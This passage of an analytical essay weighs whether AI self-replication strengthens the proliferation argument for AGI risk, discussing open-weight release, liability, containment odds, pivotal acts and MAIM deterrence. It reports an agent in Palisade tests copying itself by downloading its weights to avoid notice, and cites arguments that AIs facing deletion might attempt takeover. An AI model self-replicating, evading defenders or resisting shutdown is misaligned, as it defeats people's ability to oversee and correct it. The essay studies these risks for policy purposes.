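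The controls may work better against people who want to run a large model than against companies that want to train one. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud, and most other users would also have to rent such chips or send their requests to a company that has them. Suppliers of either service could refuse suspicious customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

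However, a careless start-up with a real address and a valid credit card would pass an identity check. To catch it, the cloud company would need to know what the start-up was training or running. The company could inspect customers' private work, or require evidence of safety tests from those using more than a certain number of chips. Requiring evidence seems more practical, and it would fit the registration of large training runs that IDAIS proposed. Neither measure would cover the smaller Qwen model, which needs a single data-centre processor that a buyer can keep in an office.

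### Limits on releasing weights

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and cut off the user. According to Axios, OpenAI would probably detect and ban a hacker using ChatGPT, but an attacker can modify and run GLM-5.2 without any provider seeing it. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's limits. He also thought much of the AI-written malware in circulation was not very good.

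Public weights also help with replication more directly. In a small share of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from the first machine. It had worked out that the model was available there, though nobody had suggested this. Downloading the weights this way avoids a large transfer between infected machines that defenders might have noticed.

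Sharing sites are therefore one place to apply controls. They could remove a dangerous model or limit anonymous downloads, but people who already had the file would keep it and could post it elsewhere. A rule that applies before the first release works much better. Governments could require independent tests of what a model can do after its refusals have been removed, and forbid publication of models above a certain level of ability. The EU code already lists a developer's release strategy and the ease of removing a model's safeguards as sources of systemic risk.

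Such a limit would make outside research harder. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers because the weights were public, and the Fudan and Toronto researchers also relied on open-weight models. Small companies and poorer countries would depend more on a few large suppliers. The developer's own government would also have to enforce the limit, which for Z.ai means China's government. A ban that applied only in America and Europe would not stop people there from downloading the next GLM model.

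### Liability

Making developers pay for the harm they cause gives careless builders a reason to take precautions, including ones that no regulator has thought of. But a developer can't pay more than it owns. CAISI put Z.ai's market value at $65 billion in July 2026, after revenue of $105 million the year before. In 2023, Anthropic gave hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophic risk. A court could take everything Z.ai had and still leave most victims of such an accident unpaid, and a smaller company could pay even less.

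SB 53 has a related gap. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework, so Z.ai's 2025 revenue would have exempted it. The exemption spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, especially when the developer gives the model away.

Lawmakers could require insurance before release, as many countries do for nuclear power stations. An insurer would then have its own reasons to check the safety work, and could refuse to cover a developer who had done none. Lawmakers could also penalize near misses, such as a model that attacks a real company during a test but does little damage. Such penalties would give developers a reason to be careful while they still had the money to pay, but might also discourage them from reporting accidents of the kind that Anthropic, for one, has so far published.

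## Whether the difference rescues the proliferation argument

Insurance and penalties would make many builders more careful, but the proliferation argument requires only one careless builder. To answer the comparison with nuclear weapons, the argument's defenders have to show that at least one of its premises is more believable for a system that can copy itself, plan and act than it was for bombs.

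### The premises, with the difference added

The premise that the ability to build AGI will spread rests on cheap chips and published research, and self-replication adds little to it. There is one odd exception. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped superintelligence could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A warhead can't spread itself this way, but the superintelligence could do so only after it had escaped, so this would make the accident bigger without making it more likely.

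Autonomy lends more support to the premise that somebody will be careless, because it widens the group of people who could cause a disaster. All nine nuclear states would rather avoid a nuclear war, which has helped protect everyone else. An AGI developer who wants no catastrophe could still cause one by misjudging what a system will do once it runs. Biologists could also cause one by accident, as the 1977 flu suggests, so this risk distinguishes AGI from nuclear weapons but not from pathogens. The argument also depends on how often training produces a seriously misaligned system that nobody wanted. Tests up to December 2026 have mostly found models overreaching on tasks people gave them.

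The difference matters most for the premise that one misaligned AGI is enough for catastrophe. Fast copying lets a small accident grow, and planning lets the copies get around people's attempts to stop them. But the premise fails if people can recover. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and calls for immediate investment in limiting what an AI could attack in the impossible cases. A government that had to switch off most of its data centres to get rid of an escaped system would suffer enormous losses, but it would still exist and could forbid the next project.

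Misaligned systems may also try to take over before they are capable enough to succeed. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI expecting deletion might prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat, or might overrate its chances. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks a model due for replacement within months may have to act at the first opportunity. If so, the first serious attempts could come from systems that people can still defeat, which would provide a warning. Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from such attempts would carry over to more capable systems. *AGI Ruin* argues that some problems will appear only in those systems, and that others may return after an early fix seemed to work.

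The remaining premise is that ordinary prevention will fail. Deterrence works by influencing the people who control a weapon, and it has probably done a great deal to keep nuclear states from using theirs. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, one of which is that the party under threat responds to incentives. The prospect of a catastrophe won't deter careless builders who don't expect one, but a threat to wreck their data centre if they start a forbidden project might.

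A released system with no owner has no cities to lose and cannot go to prison, but it might still have something at stake. *Lessons from the Cold War* suggests that an AGI that depended on human labour would destroy itself by destroying people, and proposes data centres that can't run without human staff. This would deter only a system that valued its own survival, and only while it still depended on people. Rendall and his colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects people to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

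### Fifty builders

In the earlier example, 50 builders each had an independent 2 per cent risk of a misaligned release, so the chance of at least one such release was about 64 per cent. Now suppose that people contain 95 per cent of these releases, stopping the system before it does irreversible harm. Each builder's chance of an uncontained release falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one among the 50 falls to about 5 per cent. The table gives the chance of at least one uncontained release in this and other cases.

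| Share of releases contained | 50 builders | 200 builders | 1,000 builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 39% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 95% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 18% |

With 95 per cent containment, the world can have 20 times as many builders for about the same risk. That is a large benefit, but continued growth in the number of builders would eventually cancel it.

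Self-replication affects these figures only by changing the share of releases that people contain. In the birth-death model, a release with *R* = 2 dies out by chance half the time, and one with *R* below 1 always dies out. Showing that AGI can copy itself therefore doesn't establish which row of the table applies. The botnet takedowns suggest that people would contain a model that needs a data centre more often than one that runs on cheap devices, but nobody has measured the share for either. Removing copies would not prevent the harm in Yudkowsky's protein example, where a single system causes it with a few emails.

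The calculation also assumes that builders fail independently and that each release tests containment separately. Both assumptions greatly affect the result, as the next table shows for 50 builders.

| | Builders fail independently | Builders all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| No containment | 64% | 2% |
| Each release has its own 95% chance of containment | 5% | 1.8% |
| 95% chance that people can contain every release, 5% that they can contain none | 3% | 0.1% |

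If all 50 builders rely on one safety method with a 2 per cent chance of failing, there is only a 2 per cent chance of any release. But a failure would mean 50 releases at once. Even if people had a 95 per cent chance of containing each one, there would be a 92 per cent chance of failing to contain at least one, so containment would hardly reduce the risk.

The last row covers the case where containment depends on some general fact about AGI, such as whether it can hide on household devices. The risk then can't exceed 5 per cent however many builders there are, so disaster doesn't become practically certain as they multiply.

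A shared method could have a much higher than 2 per cent chance of failing. Yudkowsky thinks that existing techniques are on course to fail for everybody. If he is right, the number of builders hardly matters, because the first AGI would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Anyone attempting a pivotal act would also be relying on techniques that don't work. The proliferation argument is therefore strongest if alignment is easy enough for a careful builder to manage but hard enough that careless ones often fail, which is reasonable to believe but is a narrower claim than "alignment is hard".

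### When other AIs already exist

Fifty builders would finish at different times. A careless start-up that built its first AGI five years after the leaders would release it into a world where companies and governments already ran powerful AI systems on far more chips. People can copy an aligned AI as easily as a misaligned one, and they can do it openly, on hardware they own.

A reader raised this objection in a comment on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch's critique of pivotal acts. The reader suggested that a safe leading project could supply vaccines against new viruses, shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, and help rivals reach agreements. Its lead in research and sales might also keep growing. In the same discussion, a commenter making this case conceded that safety work takes time and money, so a less cautious project might overtake the safe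 one.

More computing power does not guarantee a successful defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them, and the defenders find *D*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have this many zero-days:

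*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The table applies the formula to a system with 1,000 flaws.

| Flaws the defenders find | Zero-days for an attacker who finds as many | Zero-days for an attacker who finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 |
| 500 | 250 | 25 |
| 900 | 90 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the attackers benefit at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws. Later the defenders benefit, because they have already found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of land invasions. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the French defence might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

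Defenders with ten times the attacker's resources could find 900 of the 1,000 flaws and still miss nine that the attacker finds, when the attacker may need only one. Their advantage is decisive only if it lets them find every flaw. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that every flaw defenders find gets fixed, although many owners never install patches. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders do better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if both use similar AI models.

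Defence can win in the end only if defenders can protect every point of attack and full protection of a point makes attacks there fail. Software might meet both conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work, and the outlook there seems worse, because defenders would need protection against diseases nobody has designed yet. Strategic agency makes this problem more serious, because an AGI could look for the field where defenders were least prepared.

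Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects good AGIs to fail as protectors in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act as needed. An escaped system would not need anyone's trust. Byrnes concludes that only extreme measures may work, such as preventing all AGI by force, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that people could not correct. The point about trust is a good one, but it is also a problem for supporters of a pivotal act, because people who hesitate to let an AGI manage their servers have much better reason to hesitate before letting one destroy other people's chips.

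The earlier AIs would help only if they stayed aligned with people. Rendall and his colleagues warn that a system that starts out aligned may not remain so, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. If the earlier systems had the same hidden flaw as the new one, their extra computing power could be used against people.

### Using one AGI to stop the rest

Even if defenders are right that AGI is more dangerous than any earlier technology, it does not follow that one group should use an AGI to stop everyone else. Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. But he rejects the conclusion that the first group with a safe AGI should destroy its competitors' hardware.

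Critch's main objection is that the group developing AGI doesn't have to do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can help regulate the technology. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic weapons that do not need a nuclear explosion, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build and use them.

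The plan could do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company preparing to disable its competitors would have to hire people who were comfortable with that, and these employees would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or, as the company grew, to trust one another. Some would leave and reveal the plan. Competitors, who would already have a reason to hurry, would then fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and take more risks. If the company did get a powerful AGI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them, though it might be deceiving them.

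A commenter replied that most supporters of pivotal acts have considered outside help but don't expect to get it. The commenter argued that a group worried about AGI can't do much by declaring it the United Nations' job when the rest of the world isn't worried, and wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter said that the less political ability a group has, the more technical ability it needs, and vice versa, a framing Critch liked. Events since 2022 partly support both sides. Governments now test advanced models and require safety reports, much as Critch hoped, but the main laws still don't forbid building a model that can copy itself.

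The trade-off also depends on how likely the pivotal act is to go wrong. Suppose the AGI chosen for the job has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, with fatal results, and otherwise removes the danger completely. If the alternative is the 64 per cent risk from 50 builders without containment, the act cuts the risk by more than two-thirds. If people can contain 95 per cent of releases, the alternative is a 5 per cent risk, and the act quadruples it. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI for a pivotal task if it had a less than 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. That threshold makes sense almost only for someone who expects nearly everyone to die otherwise.

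This calculation leaves out retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether an AGI could disable a nuclear arsenal. The weapons are not on a network, many are on submarines, and the basic technology is so old that there is little to hack. An AGI that destroyed Russia's or China's chips might therefore leave their missiles working. Goldstein and Salib think a government that feared such an attack might also give more officers the authority to launch, or set up "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps stopping them. They consider these measures extraordinarily dangerous.

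### Threatening sabotage before AGI exists

Governments without an AGI of their own could still try to stop dangerous projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage any project of the other's that seemed likely to upset the balance of power. The sabotage would start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors with almost no human involvement.

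The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. A simple model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what protects nuclear states from each other. A first strike has probability *π* of destroying the enemy's weapons. If it fails, the attacker suffers retaliation that costs *D*, and it pays a cost *I* either way. The strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

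(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*)/*π*

With *I* at 1 and *D* at 1,000, victory has to be worth over 9,000 to justify a strike with a 10 per cent chance of success, but only about 112 if the chance is 90 per cent. Weapons that can survive a first strike keep that chance, *π*, low, so both sides can safely wait. Under the model's assumptions, the winner of a race to AGI dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate. Waiting also doesn't protect the loser from the winner's mistakes, since a misaligned AGI would ruin both.

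Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would act before a rival's project succeeded, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM applies to careless builders, because everyone would suffer if a developer lost control, which gives other countries, even allies, a reason to intervene. The largest data centres are also easy targets because their size and heat make them hard to hide underground.

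MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a version of a model saved before an attack. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. MIRI also thinks that if rivals wait until AI research is fully automated, they might have no time to respond, and that a state could approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals would struggle to see how far each other's projects had progressed.

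Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would make it very unstable. Like Rendall, they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that seemed harmless, though either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

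Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may only provide some extra years, which they hope states will use to agree on inspections. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact to deter people. For example, no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. This argument seems right about governments, which have a lot to lose and can keep talking to one another, but it is weaker for a small company that doesn't know anyone is watching. MAIM is therefore best suited to a period in which AGI takes enormous data centres, and would lose those targets if training became cheap enough to do without them.

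MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Inspectors could see a violation long before anyone had a dangerous model, although some of AI's benefits would arrive later. Yudkowsky argued for similar government action in a 2023 article in *Time*, calling for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That remedy is violent, but governments would carry it out with ordinary weapons, and nobody would have to trust an AGI.

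### Whether slower means would fail

Defenders of pivotal acts answer that regulation, treaties and deterrence are all too slow. Yudkowsky allows between six months and three years before somebody else builds a fatal AGI. Six months no longer looks far-fetched, since GLM-5.2 roughly matched the general ability of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. But whether a competitor that catches up in ability will soon cause a catastrophe depends again on how often releases happen and how many of them people contain.

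Delay is also worth more than this answer suggests. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. By his own account, then, people could solve alignment with enough time and enough chances to learn, and a treaty that held for 20 years would provide some of that time. Defenders can fairly reply that the treaty would have to hold, and that an arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a decade but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

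A pivotal act would face the same difficulty. Burning every GPU would not destroy the knowledge of how to make them, so whoever did it would have to stop others from building more until alignment was solved. The single act would become long-term control of the world's chip industry by one company or government and its AGI. Spreading the work among many people and institutions, as *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* recommends, would take more coordination, but if one of them made a mistake, the others could still correct it.
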